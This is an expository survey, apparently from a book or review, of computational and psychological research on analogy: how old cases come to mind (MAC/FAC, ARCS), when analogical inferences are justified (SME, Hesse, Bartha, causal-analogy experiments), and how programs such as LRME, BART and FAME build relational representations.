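A program can avoid the search by using an index. Forbus and colleagues explained in 1998 that PHINEAS, which derived a theory of heat flow from one of water flow, files its old examples by the behaviour they show. Other programs file past cases under abstract themes and principles. Somebody has to choose these headings, and as of 1994 nobody had indexed a large collection of structured descriptions. Such an index should also usually return the best structural match, which human memory does not do.

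### What brings an old case to mind

In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Gick and Holyoak used an insight problem about a doctor who has to destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once. In one experiment, 27 students memorised three stories before seeing the problem, supposedly for a recall test. In one story, a general captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down different roads at the same time.

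Students again did much better when told that one of the stories might help. With this hint, 11 of 12 (92%) found the solution, compared with 3 of 15 (20%) without it, and probably only one of those three had noticed the analogy. The two groups remembered the general's story equally well. In a later experiment, students memorised only that story, and 41% found the solution without a hint, though the groups were too small to rule out chance as the reason for the improvement.

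Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, investigated which kinds of similarity bring a case to mind. In their second experiment, 36 students read 32 stories, including the one about Karla the hawk. A week later, they read 20 new stories and wrote down any of the earlier stories that came to mind. Every new story shared its main events with one of the earlier ones. Some also had similar characters and objects, some had the same causal plot, and some had both. A separate group of 20 students rated from 1 to 5 how well they could draw conclusions about one story from the other.

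| Shared besides the events | Old story recalled | Soundness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and plot | 56% | 4.41 |
| Objects | 53% | 2.70 |
| Plot (the analogies) | 12% | 4.16 |
| Neither | 9% | 2.58 |

Similar objects made students far more likely to recall a story but hardly affected their soundness ratings. A shared plot raised the ratings but had little effect on recall. The students who had done the recall test gave much the same ratings, so the stories they recalled most easily included many that they considered poor guides. Plot did have some influence on recall in an earlier experiment with 30 students at MIT. They recalled the old story 44% of the time when the new one was an analogy, compared with 78% when the two stories shared objects and events and 25% when they shared only events.

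Surface matches may also suggest similar plots, since a story about two countries at war may make people think of a typical plot. To test this, Gentner and colleagues wrote stories with similar objects but different events, such as one that replaced a war between small countries with a competition for tourists. These stories still reminded people of the originals 17% of the time, compared with 7% for analogies. The students had not simply forgotten the plots, because in a fourth experiment people could use the plot to choose between possible matches when they saw them.

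Trying harder does not help people recall analogies much either. In a study by Schumacher and Gentner, which Forbus and colleagues describe, people read a list of proverbs and then a second list that resembled the first in wording or in meaning. Those told to report only matches in meaning wrote down fewer surface matches but no more analogies than the others, so they could reject matches they had recalled but could not make themselves recall better ones.

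There may be a good reason for memory to retrieve by overall similarity. Forbus and colleagues pointed out in a 1998 paper that things that look alike tend to act alike, so this kind of retrieval usually finds something useful. For example, remembering other bicycles helps a person understand an unfamiliar one.

### Are the experiments too artificial?

People in these experiments had to remember an experimenter's stories, which they had no reason to care about. Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar objected in 2000 that such experiments underestimate human memory. In their studies, people produced many more analogies when making a persuasive argument than when doing a memory task.

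People who produce an analogy, for example to argue against a budget cut, may have invented it instead of remembering it. Trench and Minervino avoided this problem in *The Role of Surface Similarity in Analogical Retrieval* (2014) by using popular films that the participants had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. They gave people a situation analogous to an episode in a film and asked for a persuasive analogy. According to Gentner's encyclopedia entry, 70% of participants used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, and 30% when it did not. A second study, using events from the participants' own lives, also found a strong effect of surface similarity.

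This answers the objection about artificial material, since people had chosen the films themselves and had a real use for them. But about a third of the participants did find the distant analogy, so retrieval favours surface similarity but is still sensitive to structure. Minervino and Trench (2024), in *Surface matches prevail over distant analogs during retrieval*, later used films again to answer the further charge that participants in the older experiments had read the stories too superficially. They concluded that surface matches still prevail.

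### MAC/FAC

A model of memory therefore has to search many cases cheaply, return mostly surface matches and cases that are alike in every way, and occasionally find a distant analogy. MAC/FAC, whose name stands for "many are called but few are chosen", does this in two stages:

1. **MAC** reduces each description to a list of how often each predicate occurs in it, which Forbus and colleagues call a *content vector*. It multiplies the counts in the target's list by the corresponding counts for each stored case and adds up the products. This sum is the *dot product*. MAC keeps the case with the highest score and any others within 10% of it.
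2. **FAC** runs SME on the target and each of the remaining cases. It returns the best match, again with any others within 10%, together with the correspondences and candidate inferences.

The MAC stage took about 0.002 seconds per case, so a million cases would take about 33 minutes instead of 46 days. Separate processors could also do the comparisons at the same time.

The earlier descriptions of water flow and heat flow show how MAC works. In the table, a predicate contributes to the score only if it occurs in both descriptions.

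| Predicate | Water | Heat | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAUSE | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| FLOW | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GREATER | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| LIQUID | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FLAT-TOP | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PRESSURE | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DIAMETER | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| TEMPERATURE | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **5** |

SME also found five pairs of statements with the same predicate in this example, and the dot product counts exactly those. It leaves out SME's other nine match hypotheses, which pair objects, or functions with different names, such as PRESSURE and TEMPERATURE. To keep descriptions from scoring higher just because they are long, MAC/FAC divides each list of counts by its vector length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared counts. The vector length is 4 for the water and √8 for the heat, so the final score is 5 / (4 × √8), or 0.44.

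MAC's score does not depend on how the statements fit together. If someone swaps two arguments in the heat description and writes FLOW(ice cube, coffee, heat, bar), heat now flows from the cold thing to the hot one, but the counts have not changed, so the score is still 0.44. Under the 1989 scoring rules, the score of SME's best mapping would fall from 5.99 to about 3.7, because the pressure statement pairs the beaker with the coffee while the flow statement now pairs it with the ice cube.

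MAC can also discard a good analogy before SME sees it. Suppose that memory contains the water case and this invented description of hot soup with a spoon in it:

```
GREATER[TEMPERATURE(soup), TEMPERATURE(spoon)]
LIQUID(soup)
FLAT-TOP(soup)
```

The dot product of the soup and heat descriptions is 7, of which 4 comes from TEMPERATURE, and the final score is 7 / (√7 × √8), or 0.94. The water case scores 0.44, far outside the 10% margin, so only the soup goes on to FAC. Under the 1989 rules, SME would have scored the water case slightly higher than the soup, at 5.99 against about 5.6. Only the water case contains an explanation of the flow.

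Forbus and colleagues tested the model on nine sets of the hawk stories. With 36 stories in memory, MAC passed on an average of 3.4 per search, and FAC kept 1.6. The final output most often contained stories alike in every way (0.78 per search), followed by surface matches (0.44) and analogies (0.22). It never contained stories that shared only events. People are reminded of these kinds of stories in the same order of frequency. FAC returned more surface matches than analogies, even though SME scores analogies higher, because MAC rarely passed analogies on.

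The fit depended on counting both attributes and relations. When the researchers counted only attributes, no setting of the two margins reproduced the human order. When they counted only relations, the order appeared only if MAC passed on about half of the memory, which defeats its purpose. These are good checks on why the model works, but the test required only the right order, not the right percentages, and used a tiny memory.

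### ARCS

ARCS, a retrieval program that Paul Thagard, Keith Holyoak and two colleagues published in 1990, uses the same kind of network as ACME, Thagard and Holyoak's mapping program. ARCS connects the target to every stored case that contains a predicate of similar meaning, using WordNet, a database of relations between words, to decide which meanings are similar. Structure, meaning and the user's purposes then all influence which case ARCS retrieves. Since almost every story contains CAUSE or IF, ARCS has to ignore such predicates to keep the network manageable, although they matter most to systematicity.

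Forbus and colleagues ran MAC/FAC and ARCS on the ARCS developers' descriptions of 100 fables and 25 Shakespeare plays. Given *West Side Story*, MAC/FAC returned only *Romeo and Juliet* and took 8 seconds. ARCS took 5,133 seconds and ranked *A Midsummer Night's Dream* just ahead of *Romeo and Juliet*. When the researchers restricted ARCS to matching identical predicates, it ranked *Romeo and Juliet* first. Letting different predicates match produces more candidates, but in a large memory most of the extra ones are irrelevant.

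MAC/FAC's designers ran these comparisons, and some of the results count against their program. On the descriptions from ARCS, for instance, MAC/FAC retrieved the hawk story even from the version that shared only its events, which people rarely do. Charles Wharton, Holyoak and others found that structural similarity has more influence on which memory comes to mind when several compete, an effect that ARCS can represent and MAC/FAC cannot. In 1996, Wharton, Holyoak and Lange wrote that there was still no consensus on whether memory is sensitive to remote analogies.

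### Experts

Specialists do better than the students in these experiments. In work by Laura Novick that Forbus and colleagues summarise, expert mathematics students were more likely than novices to recall an earlier problem with the same structure. When they recalled one that was only superficially similar, they rejected it faster. Students with intensive training in the programming language LISP also recalled structurally similar problems, despite distracting problems that looked more alike.

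MAC/FAC can explain this without a special index for experts. Forbus and colleagues suggest that experts use a more uniform set of relations to describe cases in their field, and these relations add to the dot product. In the heat example, if a novice writes HOTTER-THAN(coffee, ice cube) in place of the GREATER statement, the water and heat descriptions no longer share GREATER, and their unnormalised dot product falls from 5 to 3. A physicist who records every difference as a comparison of quantities keeps the score at 5.

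Close study can have a similar effect on non-experts. They recall more analogies after comparing two examples, or after writing out what a proverb means, than after just reading the material.

Goldwater and colleagues (2021) note a tension between the laboratory failures and the history of science, in which many distant analogies led to new insights. Expertise explains part of this tension. But a uniform vocabulary within a field helps most with cases from that field, and an analogy like Rutherford's connects two fields whose vocabularies may differ.

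### Searching with embeddings and language models

Embeddings serve the same purpose as the MAC stage without hand-written predicates. A program turns each stored text into a vector once, then looks for the vectors closest to the target's. This method has a weakness similar to MAC's, because one vector for a whole text combines its topic with its structure. The parallelogram rule for word vectors has the same bias.

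One remedy is to embed relations instead of things. A 2025 review by Petersen and colleagues describes RelBERT, a language model trained to produce a vector for the relation between two words. On multiple-choice analogy tests, RelBERT beat the much larger GPT-3, even though RelBERT had no training on analogies and GPT-3 had seen a few worked examples. But the tests supplied the candidates, so RelBERT did not have to search for them. Storing a vector for every ordered pair of words in the 82,000-word vocabulary from the earlier word-vector experiments would take about 6.7 billion vectors.

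Molly Petersen and Lonneke van der Plas, who also co-wrote the review, had trained models directly on analogies. For planet:sun::electron:nucleus, one can compare the step from planet to sun with the step from electron to nucleus, or the step from planet to electron with the step from sun to nucleus. Training improved the models on the first comparison, where each step stays within one subject, but not on the second, where each step crosses from one subject to the other.

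A large language model (LLM) can skip the search and write an analogy itself, using what it learned in training. Sultan and colleagues tried this in 2024 with GPT-3.5, according to the review. Without guidance, the model's analogies were repetitive or linked similar topics. When the researchers gave it a base and asked for an analogous paragraph, it mostly kept the text and changed the nouns. They got better results with two prompts, first asking for a suitable target and the relations it shared with the base, then asking for the text.

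GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its failures are poor evidence about current models. The change that helped is more informative, because it made the model state the shared relations before writing about particular objects. Surface similarity also affected stronger models in tests on stories, where even GPT-4 came close to human performance only when the correct analogy was a near one. Those tests offered a choice between two stories, whereas in a large memory a distant analogy has to compete with every stored case on the same topic as the target.

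## When does a good mapping justify the conclusion drawn from it?

A machine that has found a promising base and aligned it closely with the target still has to decide whether to believe the candidate inferences. The structural evaluation score of the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) measures alignment, which depends only on the two descriptions, so it can't establish whether an inference is true of the world. Falkenhainer and colleagues left that question to a later stage and wrote that structure-mapping "focuses on structural criteria only".

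In *Constraints on analogical inference*, Markman (1997) calls the step that produces an inference "copying with substitution and generation". This step can yield a false conclusion as easily as a true one.

### Heat as a fluid

Many eighteenth-century scientists took the comparison of heat with water literally. According to the caloric theory, heat was an invisible fluid that flowed from hot things to cold ones and that nothing could create or destroy. The prediction about flow was good, but the claim that heat is conserved was false, and SME would project it too.

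To see this, add a fact to each of the earlier descriptions. In the water case, the beaker loses as much water as the vial gains, because water is conserved. In the heat case, if no heat escapes elsewhere, the coffee loses as much heat as the ice cube gains. In Gentner's notation, the additions are

```
Water:  CAUSE{CONSERVED(water), EQUALS[LOSS(beaker), GAIN(vial)]}
Heat:   EQUALS[LOSS(coffee), GAIN(ice cube)]
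```

The two EQUALS statements match, and the rest of the mapping already pairs water with heat. By the published rules, SME would complete the structure with

```
CAUSE{CONSERVED(heat), EQUALS[LOSS(coffee), GAIN(ice cube)]}
```

This is the caloric theorists' explanation. The mapping also scores higher than before because it keeps all its old matches and gains new ones.

Heat, unlike energy, is not conserved. Rubbing your hands together is enough to show this, since it produces heat that was not there before. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring cannon produced heat for as long as the boring went on. But neither of the two descriptions being compared mentions friction, so nothing in them contradicts the false inference that heat is conserved. A simulation like the one PHINEAS ran on its theory of heat flow would not expose the error either, since a conserved fluid and real heat behave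 alike when a hot horseshoe cools in water.

The same mapping therefore supports one true explanation (the difference in temperature drives the flow) and one false one. A single score for the whole mapping cannot separate them. Forbus, Everett and colleagues (1997), in *Towards a Computational Model of Evaluating and Using Analogical Inferences*, extended SME to score each inference separately. *Support* is the total score of the matches that the inference relies on. *Extrapolation* is the share of the inference that is new:

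extrapolation = W(new items) / [W(new items) + W(matched items)]

where W is the total weight of the items. If every item had a weight of 1, the explanation by temperature would score 1/9, because CAUSE is its only new item and the other eight already have partners. The explanation by conservation would score 2/8, because CONSERVED is new as well. (The actual weights give lower figures.) Here the true inference does look safer. But if someone added more experiments in which one body gains the heat another loses, the support for conservation would rise with each one, and heat would still not be conserved.

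In the 1997 model, the reasoner accepts a promising inference by default and withdraws it if a contradiction turns up. The reasoner can withdraw one inference and keep the others. Forbus and colleagues point out that comparing the atom to the solar system implies that electrons have moons, and that physicists did not abandon the comparison when they found none.

### Hesse's account

The philosopher Mary Hesse offered a stricter test in a 1966 book on models and analogies in science. Hesse set out an analogy as two columns, here with the example of sound and light:

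| Sound | Light |
|---|---|
| Echoes | Reflection |
| Loudness | Brightness |
| Pitch | Colour |

The *horizontal* relations are the similarities between the two items in a row. The *vertical* relations hold within a column, and connect the properties of sound to one another, or those of light. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hesse required three things of an acceptable analogical argument in science:

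1. The horizontal relations include similarities that people can observe without a theory, such as the likeness of an echo to a reflection.
2. The vertical relations are causal, so that the property carried over has a causal link to the properties already known to be shared.
3. Nobody has shown that the two sides differ in an essential property or causal relation.

The first requirement conflicts with Gentner's rule of discarding attributes. It also seems too strict, since mathematicians reason by analogy about objects that have no observable properties. The second requirement has exceptions too. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembles the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Laboratory electricity is also attracted by points, so Franklin thought that lightning probably was too, and he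 wrote "Let the experiment be made." His argument was a good one, although he knew of no causal link between this property and the other twelve.

The caloric theory's argument that heat is a conserved fluid met Hesse's third requirement until experimenters showed that friction produces heat. In Hesse's view, that finding made the analogy unacceptable, because conservation is central to the theory of fluids. A conclusion can therefore be reasonable at one time and unreasonable later, even if the known structures align just as well. But heat does flow from hot to cold, and engineers still calculate its conduction through a wall as a flow, so rejecting the whole analogy goes too far. Whether a difference is essential depends on which conclusion someone wants to draw.

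### Bartha's objection to systematicity

The philosopher Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on analogy, makes that last point against Hesse and a more basic one against Gentner. He reads the systematicity principle as a standard for arguments, on which a more systematic mapping makes its conclusion more plausible, and argues that systematicity is neither sufficient nor necessary for plausibility.

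Bartha uses an example from Peter Achinstein to show that a good mapping is not sufficient to justify a conclusion. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, and "is congruent with", said of line segments, have the same logical properties. For instance, both are transitive. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent lines to do so. The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) would not draw this conclusion if the two relations had different names, but it would if someone wrote both as EQUIVALENT(x, y).

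The argument that systematicity is not necessary is more damaging. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is freezing today but was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago. Present-day Mars gives the more systematic mapping because it shares Antarctica's cold. But the microbes survive in spite of the cold, so the case for life on ancient Mars is stronger, although the mapping is poorer. A score that adds up matches treats every matched relation as support for the conclusion, even one that makes the conclusion less likely.

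Bartha proposes two conditions for a justified conclusion. *Prior association* requires a clear connection in the base between the features it shares with the target and the feature to be carried over. This connection can be a cause, a proof or a strong correlation. *Potential for generalization* requires that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and that no known difference between the base and the target affects a feature on which the connection depends.

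Bartha's example is that among rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, which suggests that among boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways, so counting similarities is no help. The thing to examine is the proof for rectangles. One proof uses the fact that the average of two positive numbers is never less than the square root of their product. For sides a and b,

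ab ≤ [(a + b)/2]²

and the two sides of the formula are equal only when a = b. The proof depends on this inequality, so the question is whether it extends to three numbers. It does. The faces of a box have areas ab, bc and ca, and their product is the square of the volume, so

(abc)² ≤ [(ab + bc + ca)/3]³

with equality only for the cube. Here the analogy told the mathematician where to look, and checking the critical step turned a conjecture into a proof.

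Applied to heat, Bartha's conditions distinguish the two conclusions that SME's mapping did not. The connection between pressure difference and flow requires a difference and an open path, and heat has counterparts to both. The explanation by conservation requires that nothing create or destroy the substance, but friction creates heat. This is an advantage over a score, but someone still has to identify the features that the connection depends on and know enough about the target to notice where it differs.

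### Evaluation as a separate stage

Gentner answers such objections by saying that mapping was never meant to determine what is true. The 2025 encyclopedia entry treats evaluation as a later stage with its own criteria: the inferences must be structurally consistent, must not contradict what the reasoner knows about the target, and should be relevant to the reasoner's goal, if there is one.

The defence is fair to the original theory. Gentner had already written about bad analogies in *The Structure of Analogical Models in Science* (1980), citing people who thought of chemical processes as life processes such as putrefaction. Her theory is also about how people reason by analogy, not when they should let an analogy guide them. Bartha is greatly concerned with that difference, according to a review of his 2010 book *By Parallel Reasoning* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

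But the criteria do not answer Bartha's objection. The conclusions that there is life on Mars today and that there was life on ancient Mars are both structurally consistent, compatible with what we know, and relevant to someone looking for life. The three criteria therefore give no reason to prefer ancient Mars. They can rule out an inference, but they do not measure how probable a remaining one is. A reasoner with only these criteria and a structural score would have to rank the remaining inferences by that score, which is what Bartha objects to.

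### When similarity and probability come apart

In 2008 the psychologists Hee Seung Lee and Keith Holyoak tested whether people make that mistake. They gave students descriptions of pairs of invented animals. In one pair, Animal A has blocked oil glands. It also has dry skin and strong forearms, which each tend to produce blocked glands, and a weak immune system, which tends to prevent them. Animal B has two or all three of these other features. Some students rated how similar the animals were, and others rated how likely Animal B was to have blocked glands.

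Animal B matches Animal A best if it has all three features, including the weak immune system. But that feature works against blocked glands, so an animal without it should be more likely to have them. Students' ratings followed both lines of reasoning at once: leaving out the preventive feature made the animals less similar and the blocked glands more likely. Colhoun and Gentner (2009), in *Inference processes in causal analogies*, repeated the experiment with 70 students and found the same pattern:

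| Animal B has | Similarity (out of 10) | Likelihood of the effect (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Both producing features and the preventive one | 7.5 | 74 |
| Both producing features only | 6.4 | 89 |
| One producing feature and the preventive one | 5.0 | 46 |

Holyoak, Lee and Lu (2010), in *Analogical and Category-Based Inference*, conclude that mapping is necessary for an analogical inference but not sufficient. In their theory, the reasoner learns which factors in the base produce or prevent the effect, and how strongly. It maps the base to the target, carries the causes and their strengths across, and then works out what those causes would do in the target. Suppose that two causes would produce the effect with probabilities g₁ and g₂ on their own, and that a third factor blocks it with probability p. If they act independently, the probability of the effect is

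[1 − (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂)] × (1 − p)

With invented strengths of 0.7 for each producing cause and 0.2 for the preventive one, the probability of the effect is 73% with all three factors, 91% without the preventive one, and 56% with one producing cause and the preventive one. The students' ratings follow the same order. In the theory itself, the reasoner does not know the strengths and averages over the possible values, giving more weight to those that fit the base.

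Holyoak and colleagues also revive an objection by Lance Rips, who noted that AND can replace CAUSE in a description of the solar system without changing its form, but that the analogy then gives much less reason to believe anything about the atom. Myers and Gentner (2017), in *Analogical Inferences in Causal Systems*, reply that structure-mapping distinguishes relations that constrain their arguments, such as CAUSE and PREVENT, from those that do not, such as AND. This answers Rips, but someone still has to specify which relations constrain their arguments, and that depends on what the relations mean.

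### The reply that one mapping process is enough

Colhoun and Gentner accept the finding about the animals but dispute what follows from it. They argue that blocked glands are only one of several inferences. The students must also infer, for example, that dry skin tends to block glands in Animal B. When 22 more students marked which inferences on a list were probably true, their acceptance rates followed the same order as the similarity ratings, with 81% for the animal with all three features, 54% for the one without the preventive feature and 41% for the third.

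The average partly depends on the items listed. The lists for the last two animals included an extra item, that the animal also had the missing feature, which hardly anyone accepted. Without that item the figures are 81%, 67% and 50%, so the order stays the same. However, the average is not much use for judging whether this animal has blocked glands. The same students accepted that inference 65% of the time with the preventive feature and 86% without it.

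A better reply is that mapping supplies the causes and ordinary causal reasoning then judges how likely the effect is. Colhoun and Gentner ran SME on the animals and put its support scores into a simple formula. It divides the total score of the causes that produce the effect by the total score of all the causes, including those that prevent it. With equal scores, this gives 67%, 100% and 50%, again in the right order. They offered the formula only to show that a separate step could make these judgments. It treats any effect as certain when nothing prevents it, however weak its causes are.

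They also found that students gave much the same ratings whether the causal facts were stated for Animal A, for Animal B, or for a single animal with no analogy. When both producing features and the preventive one were present, the three groups' average ratings were between 64 and 67. Each group had only about ten people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but the result fits the idea that once people know the target's causes, they reason about them in the usual way.

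Myers and Gentner tried to show that people also map the relative strength of causes, as they would any other relation. They had 32 students judge how likely an effect was in a target with one producing and one preventive cause. The students gave the effect a 62% chance when the base had shown the same producing cause overcoming two preventive ones, and 47% when the base had two producing causes and one preventive one. In a second experiment, the estimate fell from 62% to 49% when the target's preventive cause was new. Myers and Gentner conclude that students had learned that one cause was stronger than another, not just that it was strong.

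Holyoak and colleagues' theory predicts the same order. If the effect occurs despite two preventive causes, the producing cause is probably strong and the preventive ones are probably weak. Assuming that every strength is equally likely at the start, and including the theory's constant background cause, the equations give 54% against 52% for the first experiment and 54% against 41% for the second. The predicted gap in the first experiment is much smaller than the observed one, which favors Myers and Gentner, but neither experiment rules out Holyoak and colleagues' theory.

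The two accounts are closer than the dispute suggests, because both start with a mapping and then apply causal reasoning. Lee and Holyoak (2010), in *Causal Models Interact with Structure Mapping to Guide Analogical Inference*, show how these two steps depend on each other. They told 45 students about two types of an invented liver disease in rats. In Type A an enzyme triggers an antibody that partly protects the rat, and in Type B a hormone triggers it. When the report on a human patient named the substances, students could tell which type applied, so the antibody should make the disease seem less likely. When the report mentioned only "a hormone" and "an enzyme", the antibody was the only clue to the type, so it should make the disease seem more likely. The results closely matched these predictions. The same fact can therefore improve a mapping and make the conclusion less likely.

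### What a machine needs besides a mapper

A machine that acts on analogies needs descriptions that record how each factor affects the outcome. The part of the program that draws the conclusion must interpret CAUSE and PREVENT, even if SME treats them only as names. With that information, the machine could judge that life was more likely on ancient Mars than it is on Mars today. It also needs to estimate the probability of each inference separately, because the same mapping can support one conclusion and undermine another.

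The harder requirement is that the program know more about the target than the description it mapped. Checking the heat description for contradictions would never have shown that the caloric theory was wrong. The program would have had to identify what the conclusion depended on, and then look for cases, such as friction, where heat might be created. The philosopher John Norton goes further and argues that no general rule can justify analogical inferences, and that each one rests on particular facts. For example, Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just beyond the edge of the sunlight, and inferred that they were mountain tops, as they would be on Earth. The inference was sound because shadows form in the same way in both places. Norton's view gives little guidance when nobody yet knows the shared fact, as with Reid's argument for life on other planets, but where there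 is such a fact, a machine can try to check it.

How much checking is enough depends on what the machine is going to do. Bartha distinguishes conclusions that are probable from those that merely deserve investigation, and many good analogies establish only the second kind. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann, while testing synthetic compounds as treatments for spasms, noticed that meperidine made the tails of mice curve into an S. Only morphine had been known to do that, so he suspected that meperidine might also be a narcotic. The resemblance was a good enough reason to test the drug on more animals, but not to give it to patients in pain. Tests on rats, rabbits and dogs preceded those on people.

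## Can programs build the structures themselves?

The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) needs descriptions of both situations in Gentner's notation before it can compare them. Writing these by hand is too much work for a large collection of stories or problems. Lu, Ichien and Holyoak (2022), in *Probabilistic Analogical Mapping With Semantic Relation Networks*, noted that programs had learned to produce suitable descriptions within narrow subjects, but could not yet do so from text or pictures regardless of subject. Since then, researchers have begun to use large language models (LLMs) to write the descriptions.

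### Drawings

Simple drawings are one of the narrow subjects. CogSketch, a program from Forbus's group, lets a person draw objects, computes the spatial relations between them and passes the result to SME. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, give the example of a cup above a table in one sketch and a bowl above a counter in another. SME can pair the cup with the bowl because both sketches contain the relation ABOVE. The person still has to label the objects with terms from a knowledge base. Turney (2008), in *The Latent Relation Mapping Engine*, noted that this knowledge base held more than 58,000 hand-coded concepts.

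In 2017, Andrew Lovett and Forbus used CogSketch and SME to model Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test whose problems are grids of abstract figures with one missing. The model uses SME to compare neighbouring figures, describes the differences, and then compares those descriptions, much as in the geometric analogies that Tomai and colleagues modelled. When two figures fail to align, it rewrites their descriptions and tries again, which is a form of re-representation. The model did about as well as adults on the standard version of the test, and the problems it found hard were also hard for people. Its designers supplied the vocabulary of shapes and spatial relations and the ways of rewriting descriptions.

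Neural networks can learn similar puzzles directly from the images, without hand-coding. But Lu and colleagues note that one training set contained 70,000 problems and another 1.42 million, whereas a person needs only general instructions. The networks also did much worse than people when the content of the problems changed even modestly.

### Lists of words

The Latent Relation Mapping Engine (LRME) was Turney's own attempt to combine SME's kind of mapping with relations learned from text. It takes two lists of words and finds the best one-to-one pairing between them. For the solar system and the atom, the lists (here already paired correctly) are:

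| Base | Target |
|---|---|
| solar system | atom |
| sun | nucleus |
| planet | electron |
| mass | charge |
| attracts | attracts |
| revolves | revolves |
| gravity | electromagnetism |

The program works in four steps:

1. **Finding phrases.** It takes every pair of terms within a list and searches 50 billion words of web text for short phrases that contain both. For "sun" and "solar system", one result was "a sun centered solar system illustrates". Turney's twenty test problems produced about two million phrases.
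2. **Making patterns.** It replaces the two terms with X and Y, and some of the other words with wild cards, which gives patterns such as "X centered Y". It keeps the 33,240 patterns that the most pairs share.
3. **Comparing relations.** It counts how often each pattern occurs with each pair of terms, smooths the counts and compares the pairs by cosine, as Turney's earlier method did.
4. **Mapping.** It tries every complete pairing M and keeps the one with the highest score:

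score(M) = Σ sim(aᵢ:aⱼ, M(aᵢ):M(aⱼ))  (summed over all pairs with i < j)

Here M(a) is the partner of a. With seven terms on each side, there are 7! = 5,040 pairings to try, and each requires 21 comparisons.

Ten of the problems were scientific analogies and ten were common metaphors, such as describing an argument as a war. LRME paired 91.5% of the terms as Turney intended, and got 15 of the 20 problems completely right. Twenty-two of Turney's colleagues averaged 87.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The best method that compared only the words themselves, ignoring relations, scored 56%, or 77% with hand-labelled parts of speech.

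LRME also gained from connected knowledge. Turney made 200 small problems by choosing three pairs of terms at random from the larger ones. LRME scored 93.3% when it used only those three terms on each side and 97.3% when it could also use the rest of the terms from the larger problem. A method that compared single words gained nothing from the extra terms. LRME shows a weak form of systematicity, since each match in its score depends on how well it fits with all the others.

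LRME still depends heavily on the person who writes its lists of terms. The atom's list includes charge but not mass, although nuclei and electrons have mass, and the solar system's list leaves out the sun's heat. Because every term has a partner and there are no irrelevant terms, LRME never has to choose between mass and temperature, as SME did. Turney conceded that the program was not immune to the criticism by Chalmers and colleagues that the human does more work than the computer, and he wanted to add irrelevant words in later work.

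### Learning what a relation is

LRME measures how similar two relations are, but it was not meant to explain how a mind acquires relations. Several psychological models address this question, starting with how a network of simple units could represent a relation. *Distributed Representations of Structure* (Hummel and Holyoak, 1997) presented LISA, a model in which each predicate and object is a pattern of activity over many units. Similar meanings have overlapping patterns, so HARM can be closer to INJURE than to HEAL, whereas in SME all three are simply different.

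Overlapping patterns make it hard to record who did what to whom. LISA solves this with timing. In "the hammer hits the nail", the hammer's pattern is active at the same time as the pattern for the thing that hits, and the nail's pattern is active with the one for the thing that is hit. LISA can also match predicates with different numbers of arguments, for instance a large animal with the larger of two animals. SME would not pair these, for much the same reason it could not pair HOTTER-THAN with GREATER. But people still had to write LISA's statements by hand.

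A related model, DORA, learns predicates by comparing examples and keeping what they share, and LISA can take these predicates as input. In *Comparison and Mapping Facilitate Relation Discovery and Predication*, Doumas and Hummel (2013) tested one of DORA's predictions in two experiments on people. They confirmed that comparison and mapping help people discover new higher-order relations, for example that two circles have the same shape in the same way that two squares do. If this is right, mapping helps to produce descriptions as well as using them.

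BART, a later model, learns relations between words from labelled examples. Lu, Wu and Holyoak (2019), in *Emergence of analogy from relation learning*, started from word vectors with 300 numbers each, which a neural network had learned from text. They then gave the model pairs of words labelled with a relation, such as love and hate for opposites. One difficulty is that love and hate are opposites in different respects from rich and poor. BART therefore also re-sorts the features of each pair by how much the two words differ on them, so that the largest differences line up whatever they are about. If f is the resulting list of features and w a list of weights learned for one relation, Lu and colleagues compute the probability that the relation holds as

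P(relation | f, w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f·w))

BART calculates the probability that a pair of words is an example of each relation it has learned, and uses the list of probabilities to describe how the words are related. A pair such as mother:baby can therefore score highly on two relations at once, which the parallelogram's single step cannot represent. Using these descriptions, BART solved simple verbal analogies about as accurately as people, but the researchers still supplied the names of the relations and the labelled examples.

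Probabilistic analogical mapping, which Lu, Ichien and Holyoak published in 2022, uses BART's output to map larger situations. It represents each situation as a network, with concepts as nodes and relations as links, and describes each node and link with a list of numbers. For "the hammer hits the nail", the nodes are "hammer", "hit" and "nail", and each pair of nodes has a link. The program then finds the most probable pairing of nodes between two situations, given the similarity of their nodes and links. Lu and colleagues found that the model accounted for human performance on a task that required combining several relations, such as matching clothing, sweater and turtleneck with weapon, gun and rifle. It also accounted for human performance in several classic studies of adults and children. *Zero-shot visual reasoning through probabilistic analogical mapping* (2022) extends the method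 to images.

### Extracting relations for named entities

Jacob, Shani and Shahaf (2023), in *FAME*, returned to Turney's task with better tools. Their program also takes two lists, but only of nouns, and some of them may have no partner. With seven entities on each side, this raises the number of possible mappings from 5,040 to about 131,000. FAME works as follows:

1. **Collecting relations.** For each two entities in a list, it gathers phrases that connect them, such as "revolve around" for the Earth and the sun. The phrases come from databases of commonsense facts, a large collection of statements extracted from the web, Google's search suggestions, and GPT-3, an early LLM.
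2. **Comparing relations.** It turns each phrase into an embedding and compares phrases by cosine, so "revolve around" can match "orbit". It groups phrases with similar meanings, such as "revolve around" and "circle around", so that they do not count twice, and adds up the similarities of the best-matching groups.
3. **Mapping.** It uses a *beam search*, which starts from the most promising small mappings and repeatedly extends the best 20 by one more pair of entities. It stops when the score no longer rises.

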